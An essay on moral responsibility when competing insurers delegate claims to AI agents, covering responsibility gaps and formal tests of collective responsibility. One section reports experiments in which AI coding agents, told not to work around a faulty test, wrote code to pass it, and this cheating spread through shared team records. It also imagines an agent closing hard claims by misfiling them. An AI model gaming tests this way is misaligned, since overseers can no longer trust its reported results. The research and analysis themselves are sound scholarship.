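Responsibility for design is the part of Thompson's account that applies best to competing companies, and one of his own cases shows how. Before the financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess how risky their securities were. An agency that refused to give a good rating would soon lose the client, and probably others too. Rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, and some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. The agencies were separate companies competing for the same customers, much like the ten insurers.

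Thompson thinks investigators could identify the people responsible inside the rating agencies, but he is more interested in a proposal to change how the market worked. An independent board would choose which agency rated each new security, and the bank would pay that agency whether or not the bank liked the rating, so an agency could no longer win business by being lenient. The Senate adopted the idea, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

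An equivalent for the insurers would have to remove the 4 units that a firm gains by delegating. A charge of more than 4 on any firm that dropped sign-off would make keeping it the better choice, whatever the other nine did. An official who had the power to impose the charge, knew what was coming and did nothing would be responsible in Thompson's sense, even if no single insurer could have prevented the harm. Rival states have no such official above them. They better fit what Van de Poel and his co-authors call an "occasional collection", a group without a common aim that we can still reasonably expect to organise itself to avoid harm. The states' duty would then be to create the missing authority. However, a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral theories will agree on a fair way to divide responsibilities. Rival states' conflicting interests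 are a further obstacle to agreement.

Thompson's cases provide stronger evidence that organisations need redesigning than that anyone will redesign them. Officials ignored or weakened many of the 11 September commission's recommendations, and the new intelligence director it proposed never got authority over budgets and staff. The rating agencies supported a 2006 reform that barred the regulator from examining the substance of their ratings. Companies that profit from a bad design often have some influence over attempts to change it, and insurers that save money by delegating would have a reason to use that influence.

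### Supply chains and competitors

Much of the recent writing about many hands in AI concerns companies that supply one another rather than compete. An insurer's claims agent may depend on one company that trained the model, another that runs it in its data centres and a third that built it into claims software. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that each company controls its own part but typically none controls the whole. If the model is biased, every product that relies on it inherits the bias. A customer may notice a problem without being able to tell where in the chain it started.

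*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why the customer may get no warning of a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential, or may not realise they have created one. A risk may also appear only when several companies' products interact. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, which is close to applying Thompson's personal criteria to firms. This requires knowing who supplies whom, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on these relationships as relatively underdeveloped.

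Still, the companies in a supply chain have contracts and flows of data between them that an investigator can follow, though the contracts don't always help the injured party. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes in its summary of Cobbe and colleagues' paper that large providers can impose standard terms that disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services. The firm suggests that regulators and other critics of standard contracts may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate separate ones in chains that change so often. Courts have made some progress too. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has held several companies responsible for the same chain of data processing, jointly where they had common interests in it, but has usually excused them from stages they didn't influence.

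Rival insurers have no such contracts with one another, and their contributions also combine differently. The suppliers of a claims agent each provide something it needs. If the agent wrongly rejects a claim, each supplier can be a cause in the ordinary sense that the rejection wouldn't have happened without its part, so there are too many causes to choose from. When all ten insurers have delegated, the harm would have happened even if any one of them had not, so by the same test none is a cause. Better records would help with the supply chain but would do little in the case of the ten insurers, whose choices are already known.

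The two situations can overlap, because rivals often buy from the same supplier. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues found that AI supply chains were consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If all ten insurers rented their agents from one provider, that provider might be able to see how many had dropped sign-off, and it could refuse to run agents for those that had. It would have the knowledge and the power that Thompson looks for. But the insurers pay the provider, much as the banks paid the rating agencies, and if it insisted on sign-off it could lose them to a provider that didn't.

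## Matthias's responsibility gap

The difficulty Matthias describes can arise with one person and one machine, whereas Thompson's problem of many hands requires many people. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the cost.

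Matthias then gives the vehicle the ability to learn. It films each stretch of ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and later avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this vehicle drives into a hole, the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and contained no mistakes, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument behind the example runs as follows:

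1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. People control a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
5. So when a learning machine causes harm, it can happen that nobody deserves the blame.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, which Matthias takes for granted. He bases premise 2 on the role of operating manuals. A manual describes how the machine will behave, which transfers control, and therefore responsibility, from the maker to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns a house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because nobody expects candles to explode. No manual can list in advance what a machine will do after it has learned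 from its surroundings.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the gap look wider than it is, since the law can make someone pay for a harm even if they weren't at fault, as it might with the bakery's van. The argument is more convincing if it is only about blame.

### How programmers give up control

Matthias supports premise 3 with a short history of programming, in which each new technique removes some of the programmer's control. A traditional programmer writes every instruction, can inspect the whole program at any moment, and is to blame for every error in it. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, no longer decides the order in which the computer works through them, but can still read and correct any rule.

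An artificial neural network has no such rules to read. It stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, called weights, and its makers can find out what it will do only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error and may go on learning after it has gone into use, so its behaviour may change after it has been tested. Matthias's example is a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in a tall office building. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should keep idle lifts waiting there, then stop when the conference ends. It may be possible to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time. But they have to make mistakes along the way, and one of those might make an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting.

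Genetic programming further reduces the programmer's control, because a process modelled on evolution writes the program. Autonomous agents reduce it too, since they act out of their makers' sight and nobody may learn of a fault until long afterwards.

Matthias doesn't think people can close the gap by checking the machine's decisions. Some machines work too fast for their operators to check or have more information than they do, and sometimes supervision costs too much. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. The program would be pointless if a pathologist had to confirm each diagnosis. The ten insurers, by contrast, removed a human check they already had. If their agents do something unexpected that a claims handler would have caught, the insurers can't say that no human check was available.

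### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates for blame one at a time. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

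The programmers built the aircraft to make its own choices, and the more autonomous it is, the harder those choices are to attribute to them. The officer who ordered the mission did not control what the aircraft did once it arrived. Sparrow allows that an army could insist on blaming the officer anyway, but officers would then sometimes take all the blame for actions they did not control. The only remaining candidate is the machine, which nobody can punish. Sparrow thus gives the defence of premise 4 that Matthias left out. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) calls Sparrow's passage about blaming the officer the classic statement of the argument.

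The two also disagree about what to do. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines and calls for changes in moral practice and the law. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the people it kills, so armies should not use these weapons. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but objects to a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

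Sparrow also expected competition to undermine human approval, the obvious safeguard. The manager of a US Army robotics programme assured him that a human operator would approve every decision to use lethal force. Sparrow thought the rule would not last, because the pace of battle keeps increasing and a human operator may become a disadvantage. Armies would then face the insurers' problem, but keeping human approval would have far worse consequences for an army than for an insurer.

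Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible but think he overlooked a possibility. A person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Victims would then have someone to question. But this person may not be blameworthy, because someone can agree to take the blame without deserving it.

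### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow both focus on blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow, and their paper *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes four gaps.

- A culpability gap opens when AI makes an outcome so hard to predict or control that everyone involved has a good excuse. This is the gap Matthias described.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain their own decisions to those affected, like a doctor who doesn't know why a system reached the diagnosis she passed on.
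- A public accountability gap opens when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because it relies on a private company's software.
- An active responsibility gap opens when the people who design or use AI are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

In terms of the bakery example, the two accountability gaps concern who is answerable, and the active responsibility gap concerns forward-looking responsibility. Competition probably widens this last gap the most. An insurer's managers may know they ought to keep some human checks, but lack the motivation when they lose customers every month they do so. That would be true even if they could predict everything their AI agents did.

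Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps existed before learning machines. Bureaucracies and corporations can create them too, which earlier writers called the problem of many hands. AI increases the number of people involved and adds opacity.

Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and suit people's abilities. For an insurer, this might mean having a claims manager who understands the agent well enough to know when to stop it. But this control costs money, and a firm that pays for it alone could end up like the one that refuses to delegate while nine rivals do.

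### Denials of the gap

The most direct denial of the gap is that people who knowingly use an unpredictable machine are to blame for using it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, argues this against premise 1, the claim that blame needs control. A driver who knows he has epilepsy is responsible if he has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he set off. An officer who arms a child soldier is likewise responsible if the child kills civilians. Nobody can predict exactly when a self-driving car will crash, but everyone knows it might hit a cyclist, and its user should have considered that risk. The chapter accepts that a gap remains when the harm was unforeseeable.

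Matthias anticipates part of this reply. In a footnote he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what a particular lift did. In another footnote he dismisses statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, because they don't guarantee against error. That standard is too strict. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many will and would be negligent to ignore that number. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful if "predict" means foreseeing the particular act.

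Still, knowing about a risk isn't enough for blame. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, yet most driving is blameless. The driver with epilepsy is blameworthy only if the risk was unreasonable, which depends on how often he has seizures and whether he could have taken a bus. Whether a firm takes an unreasonable risk by deploying an agent likewise depends on how likely serious harm is and what else the firm could do.

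Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges premise 3 differently, by asking people who believe in gaps to say more about when they occur. This is a fair demand, because almost every machine is a little unpredictable, and Matthias never says how much unpredictability excuses a machine's maker. Königs also asks why a gap would matter and thinks we needn't worry much if one occurs. The handbook chapter defends the same view. Engineers can often repair the system so that the harm doesn't happen again, and people can honour the victims, for instance with a funeral, without punishing anybody.

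Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a good reason to worry anyway: people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. A firm under pressure from rivals may put off paying for repairs if nobody will blame it. But in the ten-firm example there may be nothing to repair, since the harm can occur while every agent works as its owner intended.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard rejects premise 4. He treats responsibility as a richer and more flexible practice than Matthias does, and argues that people can hold an AI system to account by sanctioning it and correcting its behaviour. Correcting a system is worthwhile but doesn't imply that it was to blame, since engineers also correct faulty pumps without blaming them. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, also rejects premise 4, but because he thinks AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people, which brings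 the discussion back to the problem of many hands.

### Does the gap reduce to older problems?

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups, so it was never a separate problem. Which of the two it reduces to depends on what kind of agent we take an AI system to be.

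In a 2024 extended abstract, Llorca Albareda argues that the supposed gap depends on a failure of control, in which the machine acts and the people around it don't control what it does. So we first have to decide whether the machine is a moral agent. Some philosophers think it isn't, and others think it is but can't be responsible for what it does. On both views only people can be responsible, and since many people helped build and use the machine, we are left with the problem of many hands. The remaining view is that the machine is a moral agent and can be responsible. Llorca Albareda thinks this view leads us to understand AI through the idea of a responsible collective agent, so we would have to stop looking only for responsible individuals.

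We don't need a new concept to assign responsibility when an insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects a claim. If the agent is only a tool, we should examine the people who chose its data, trained it, sold it and switched it on. If the agent can itself be responsible, we should ask whether the insurer, including its staff and agents, is responsible as a single body.

Llorca Albareda blames the confusion on a habit of giving each new technology its own branch of ethics, which Sætra and Danaher call "ethical proliferation". People who study AI alone can mistake an old problem for a new one. He still thinks AI gives people new things to be responsible for, such as very large databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

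His reduction fits most commercial AI, which does pass through many hands, but it fits less well when one person does all the work. If an inventor builds, trains and deploys a learning robot by herself, and it injures a neighbour in a way she couldn't have foreseen, Matthias's question about blame still arises. Conversely, it would be just as hard to say who was responsible for the ten firms' shared harm if every agent followed a fixed, predictable formula.

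The meaning of the reduction also depends on which problem of many hands we have in mind. The handbook chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to decide how much blame each deserved. If the gap reduces to a problem like this, it disappears, because somebody is to blame. If it reduces to van de Poel's stronger version, in which no individual is responsible, the reduction explains where the gap comes from but doesn't identify anyone to blame.

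In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) also treat machines and groups together, but they consider the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and prefer the term "control gaps". That term suits the ten firms quite well, since they lack control but not knowledge.

### Unpredictable agents and foreseeable outcomes

Matthias's argument concerns what a particular machine does. In the ten-firm example, the harm depends on how many firms have delegated, not on what any one agent does on a given day. An insurer may not know which claims its agent will get wrong, but it can know that widespread delegation will leave too few people checking. There are also public warnings about such outcomes. Critch described the production web in 2021, and Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. These forecasts may be wrong, but they are enough to rebut the claim that nobody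 could have foreseen such an outcome. Premise 3 can therefore be true of every machine in an industry without being true of the industry's overall result.

Agents that behave well in separate tests may also do something unexpected as a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, each experiment with its design and predictions written down beforehand. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

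7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that showed teammates' earlier work and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

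Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

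Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The results also depended on the model. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

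These results support premise 3 in a way that Matthias did not foresee. He thought machines became unpredictable because they kept learning while in use. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, but their behaviour still changed greatly depending on what they saw other agents do. A firm that had tested one agent and found that it cheated 7% of the time could have been honestly surprised by a rate of 94%.

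It would have less excuse if it had tested agents in groups. Vaid expected cheating to spread once it was accepted, because people also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. After these experiments, it will be harder to claim the same surprise, at least for agents that share a record of their work.

The experiments are weaker evidence about rival firms. One researcher ran all the agents and could read everything they wrote, whereas the ten insurers can't read one another's logs. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Suppose the insurers' agents all consulted a common database of settled claims, and one agent found a way to close difficult cases by misfiling them. The trick could spread to the other firms, and no insurer could discover this by testing only its own agents. If competitive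 adoption does create a responsibility gap, it is most likely to be in a case like this. Even then, each insurer would have known that it was connecting its agent to nine others it had never tested, so the reply about the driver with epilepsy would still partly apply.

Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents should be able to reverse an acceptance. Measures like these could make the insurers' agents more predictable without giving any insurer a reason to bring back human sign-off.

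| | Problem of many hands | Responsibility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty | Many people or firms contribute to one result | Makers and operators can't predict what a machine, or a group of machines, will do |
| Condition of blame that fails | Control, if no contributor could have prevented the result alone; in other cases no condition fails, but the people who meet them are hard to find | Knowledge of what the machine will do, and therefore control over it |
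| Would it remain if the machines were fully predictable? | Yes | Not for blame, though gaps in public accountability and active responsibility could remain |
| Likely remedy | Investigate each contributor's part, appoint someone to watch the whole, and bind all rivals with one rule | Test agents together, limit their use, or have someone accept responsibility in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens propose |

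## Tests for whether any single firm is responsible

The shared harm occurs if six of the ten insurers delegate, so when all ten have done so, each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened even if it had not delegated. Whether that clears the firm depends on the test of responsibility. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined several tests precisely enough to apply to the ten firms, and every firm is responsible under some of them and none is under others.

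### Causes that make no difference

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, under which an action is a cause of a result only if the result would not have happened without it. As the comparison with supply chains showed, none of the ten firms passes this test. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes the same difficulty in an election won 11–0. Changing one vote would not have changed the winner, so no single vote was a but-for cause of the victory.

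This is hard to accept, because the ten delegations together plainly caused the harm. Legal theorists handle such cases with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An action is a cause if some set of things that actually happened was enough to produce the result with that action but not without it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, give the example of three walkers who together lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger, though any two of them could have done it. No walker could have lifted it alone, so each was a necessary member of a sufficient pair and helped cause the rescue.

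In the same way, the harm occurs if any six of the ten firms delegate, but not if only five do. There are 210 possible groups of six, and each firm belongs to 126 of them, so every firm is a cause.

The order of events can complicate this. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw would have been enough to break the bottle, but it didn't. If the insurers' breakdown comes the day after the sixth firm delegates, the later firms' delegation, like Billy's throw, did not cause it. If it comes years afterwards, when all ten rely on their agents, all ten are causes. The verdicts below assume that all ten were relying on their agents.

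They also assume a sharp threshold at six. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, stresses that one thing causes another only relative to a model of the situation, so people who agree on the definition of a cause can still disagree about which model fits the world. If each extra insurer without human sign-off made breakdowns slightly worse, every firm would be a but-for cause of a small part of the damage. The claim that one firm makes no difference therefore depends on the evidence for a threshold.

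### A fifth each

Chockler and Halpern measure degrees of responsibility instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A firm is pivotal if its own choice decides the result, given what the others do. If *k* is the smallest number of other firms that would have to change their choices to make the firm pivotal, its degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if it was not a cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

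An insurer is pivotal when exactly five of its rivals delegate. All nine rivals have delegated, so four of them would have to switch before the insurer became pivotal. *k* is therefore 4, and each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/5. Each delegating firm's degree would be 1/2 if only seven firms had delegated, and 1 if only six had.

The firms' degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. Ten firms with a fifth each add up to 2, while six firms with a degree of 1 add up to 6. The degree also falls whenever another firm joins. If an insurer is one of six delegators, its responsibility halves when a seventh joins, although its conduct hasn't changed and the harm is no smaller.

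Chockler and Halpern don't present this as a measure of moral responsibility. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. They also define a degree of blame, the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

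Suppose the insurers choose at the same time, and one of them thinks it equally likely that five rivals or all nine will delegate. Its degree of blame is the average of 1 and 1/5, which is 0.6. If it were certain that all nine would delegate, its degree of blame would be 0.2. So a firm that correctly predicts that all its rivals will delegate gets less blame for delegating than one that thinks its own choice might be decisive. Degree of blame is therefore a reasonable measure of expected influence, but a poor guide to how much criticism a firm deserves.

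### Avoiding one's own part

Braham and van Hees set three conditions for moral responsibility: the agent chose autonomously, its conduct was a cause of the result under the NESS test, and it had a reasonable opportunity to act in a way that was less likely to contribute to the result. An agent can meet the third condition even if the result was unavoidable.

Braham and van Hees defend this with a case of two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. The second sniper would have shot anyway, so the first could not have saved the victim. But the first could have refused to take part in the killing, and they hold him responsible because he didn't.

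Braham and van Hees score each action by counting the situations in which it would not contribute to the harm, including only situations that could arise if everyone else acted rationally. Delegating is always the better choice for an insurer, so the only situation that could arise is the one in which all nine rivals delegate. In that situation, delegating contributes to the harm and scores 0, while refusing does not contribute and scores 1. The firm is responsible because it could have refused and refusing scores higher. By the same reasoning, all ten insurers are responsible. Braham and van Hees reach this conclusion about farmers who overgraze a shared pasture, each of whom is responsible if he contributed and could reasonably have kept fewer cows there.

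The verdict depends heavily on the word "reasonably". A driver who hands over his car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the thief uses it, and a farmer whose family would starve need not keep every cow at home. An insurer that refuses alone ends at −7 instead of −3. If it can survive that loss, it is responsible for its part in the harm. If refusing would bankrupt it, it may not be responsible, and if refusing would bankrupt each of the ten insurers, nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave the question of which alternatives are reasonable to moral theory.

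### Power to prevent the result

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test. They represent a decision procedure as a tree. At each branching point, one or more agents each choose an action, and their choices together determine the next point. Every path ends in either yes or no.

An agent can guarantee an outcome at a given point if it has a plan that produces it whatever the others do. Naumov and Tao find these points by working backwards from the ends of the tree. An agent can guarantee "no" at any end marked "no", and at any earlier point where one of its actions leads only to points where it can guarantee "no". An agent is responsible for an outcome if it could have guaranteed the opposite at some point on the path actually taken.

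Their first example is the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles. The President can authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. But suppose an enemy attacks and the President orders no response. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, since an officer might have refused to turn a key. Neither officer could have guaranteed one either, so nobody is responsible for the failure to respond.

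Naumov and Tao call a result of several agents' actions a "responsibility gap", or a "responsibility void", if no single one of those agents is responsible for it. The second name is clearer because the problem is unrelated to the unpredictable machines that worried Matthias.

By this test, the case of the ten insurers has a responsibility void. No firm can guarantee that the harm won't happen, because the other nine can cause it without that firm. The void remains if the firms choose in turn and all ten delegate. When the first firm chooses, the other nine may still delegate, and when the last one chooses, nine already have. A firm can prevent the harm only after four others have refused, because its own refusal then leaves at most five firms to delegate, too few to cause the harm.

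Any five firms could have prevented the harm together, and there are 252 such groups. Each of them needed all five of its members.

| Test | Condition | All ten delegate | Exactly six delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | The harm would not have happened without the firm | No firm | Each of the six |
| NESS | The firm belongs to a set of delegations that is enough for the harm, but would not be without it | Every firm | Each of the six |
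| Degree of responsibility | 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest changes by others that make the firm pivotal | 1/5 for each firm | 1 for each of the six |
| Avoidable contribution | The firm contributed and had a reasonable way not to | Every firm | Each of the six |
| Guaranteed prevention | At some point the firm could have ruled out the harm, whatever the others did | No firm, though any five could have done so together | No firm if all choose at once; if they choose in turn, any firm that delegates after four refusals |

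The last column shows how strict Naumov and Tao's prevention test is. When exactly six firms delegate at the same time, each is pivotal, meaning it could have averted the harm by refusing. Under the test, none of them is responsible, because none could count on the other four firms to refuse.

### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao analyze a case in which a university dean can approve or reject a proposal, or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret majority ballot. They conclude that no committee member is ever responsible, even one on the winning side of a 2–1 vote, because no member can guarantee either result. They find that the dean is always responsible, including for the committee's decisions, because the dean could have decided the other way at the start.

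Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a given point if the agent can guarantee either a "yes" or a "no" from there. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every possible route through it includes a point where someone is a dictator. The dean's procedure qualifies because the dean is a dictator from the start. A simplified US Senate, with two senators and a Vice President who breaks ties, doesn't qualify. The Vice President is a dictator when the senators disagree, but when they agree, no single person could have prevented the result.

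Their theorem covers procedures in which everyone knows what has already happened. In such a procedure, every outcome has at least one responsible agent if and only if the procedure is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship always leaves someone responsible because the dictator could have prevented whatever happened.

The other half starts from the first point on any route at which someone can guarantee an outcome. Suppose Ann can guarantee "yes" there but not "no". As long as she can guarantee "yes", nobody else can guarantee "no". If she keeps playing for "yes", the others can respond so that she never becomes able to guarantee "no". The procedure then ends in "yes" although nobody ever had the power to prevent it, which is a void. So if there are no voids, Ann must be able to guarantee both outcomes at that first point, which makes her a dictator.

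The theorem's limits matter in practice. When people lack information, the existence of a plan that would have worked is not enough to make them responsible. For example, someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one, but didn't know which it was. When Naumov and Tao require agents to know their plan, the exact match with elected dictatorships no longer holds. It also fails when there are three possible outcomes, because an agent may be able to block each of them without being able to guarantee any.

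### Adding a regulator

Suppose a regulator first decides whether to ban delegation. If it permits delegation and all ten firms delegate, the regulator is responsible for the harm, because a ban would have prevented the harm whatever the firms wanted. The regulator is responsible by all five tests, with a degree of 1, as long as a ban was a reasonable option. Adding the regulator doesn't change the verdicts on the firms.

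But the regulator can only prevent harm, not guarantee it, just as the President can stop a launch but can't ensure one, so the regulator is not a dictator. If it permits delegation and only three firms delegate, no harm occurs, and nobody is responsible for that result because neither the regulator nor any firm could have guaranteed harm. The veto therefore closes the responsibility void only for cases where harm occurs.

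Assigning responsibility only for bad outcomes is enough for most purposes, because people rarely need someone to blame when nothing has gone wrong. It also makes the theorem less discouraging. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, take this approach and find many procedures that leave no responsibility void and don't need a dictator.

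In one of their cases, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it, as in many US states. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible by the prevention test, because neither could have guaranteed that he would live, whichever decided first. A ban on delegation that needed the consent of two regulators would have the same defect. If either regulator could impose the ban alone and neither did, both would be responsible for the harm.

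### When the firms move in turn

Other definitions depend more on the order in which the firms acted. Mohsen and Naumov describe one, "seeing to harm", in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026). Under this definition, the responsible agent is the one whose action removed the last chance of avoiding the harm. If the ten insurers delegate one after another, the responsible agent is the sixth insurer.

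Singling out the sixth firm has some merit as a deterrent, although it seems unfair when five others had already done the same thing. The sixth firm gains only 1 by delegating, because it also suffers the harm it triggers. If the firms choose in turn, a charge of slightly more than 1 would therefore stop delegation at five firms, whether it fell on every firm that delegated or only on the sixth. A charge on the sixth firm alone would never have to be collected, while a general charge would cost the first five firms money. Either works only if the firms can see how many have already delegated. The charge of more than 4 described earlier doesn't depend on that, because it deters a firm whatever its rivals do. The smaller charges would also leave the first five firms better off than the rest, so firms might race to be among them.

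In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov extend responsibility to earlier choices. Imagine two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg would kill the fish in a river. The first factory dumps its load, then the second does too. The first could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, and by the time the second chose, the fish were doomed. Nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense. But if the first factory had held back, the second would have had the power to save the fish and would have been responsible if they died. Jiang and Naumov call the first factory second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible.

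Third-order responsibility is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible at the first or second order, and higher orders are defined the same way. It can be proved that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible for it at order *n* or lower.

Under their formula, the first six of the ten insurers are fifth-order responsible, and the last four are not responsible at any order. When each of the first six chose, five refusals could still have prevented the harm. If one of them had refused, four more refusals would have been enough, and after four refusals the next firm could have prevented the harm by itself. The last four firms could not have prevented the harm even if all of them had refused.

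Dividing responsibility this way is more sensible than blaming only the sixth firm. It also assigns responsibility to individual firms, whereas group responsibility leaves 252 overlapping groups whose members can all blame one another. But a victim would hardly recognise fifth-order responsibility as blame. The division also depends on each firm choosing once, in a known order. Real insurers run trials, expand them and sometimes withdraw them, so it may be unclear which six came first.

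### Designing for more than one responsible agent

Mohsen and Naumov ask how to arrange control so that somebody will be responsible for any harm. A procedure has "peer *k*-oversight" if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents are responsible by the prevention test. In their example, six factories each dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes, and four loads in the same lake kill its fish. If one AI agent directs all six factories, only that agent is responsible for any deaths. If one agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three, then whatever one does, the other has a choice that keeps all the fish alive, so both are responsible if any die.

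They prove that if some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents also achieves it, and they give a fast method for finding one.

The ten insurers would have 2-oversight if two owners held five firms each. Either owner could prevent the harm by keeping sign-off at all five of its firms. If one owner delegates at all five of its firms, the other ends at about −11 in total if it refuses at all five of its own, and at −15 if it delegates at all five. It would rather refuse, because the harm would hit five of its firms instead of one. The drawback is that the market would have two owners instead of ten, which competition authorities would be right to dislike.

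A licensing scheme could go further without any mergers. Suppose firms had to apply one at a time for permission to delegate, and the number of existing permits determined which official decided. The first official would decide when there were no permits, the second when there was one, and so on up to the sixth, who would decide when there were five. Any of the six could keep the number from rising by refusing every application, so all six would be responsible if the harm occurred. By Mohsen and Naumov's method, six is the most that any division of control over these decisions can achieve. This result doesn't show whether six officials who could all blame one another would be more careful than one.

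### Voids, fragmentation and diffusion

The avoidance test can leave voids too. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees imagine two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where, so one goes to the station and the other to a café. Neither had a choice that made a missed meeting less likely, so neither is responsible for it. If the ten insurers had picked incompatible data formats without knowing what the others would choose, they might be in the same position. But each insurer that drops sign-off knows which of its two options contributes to the harm.

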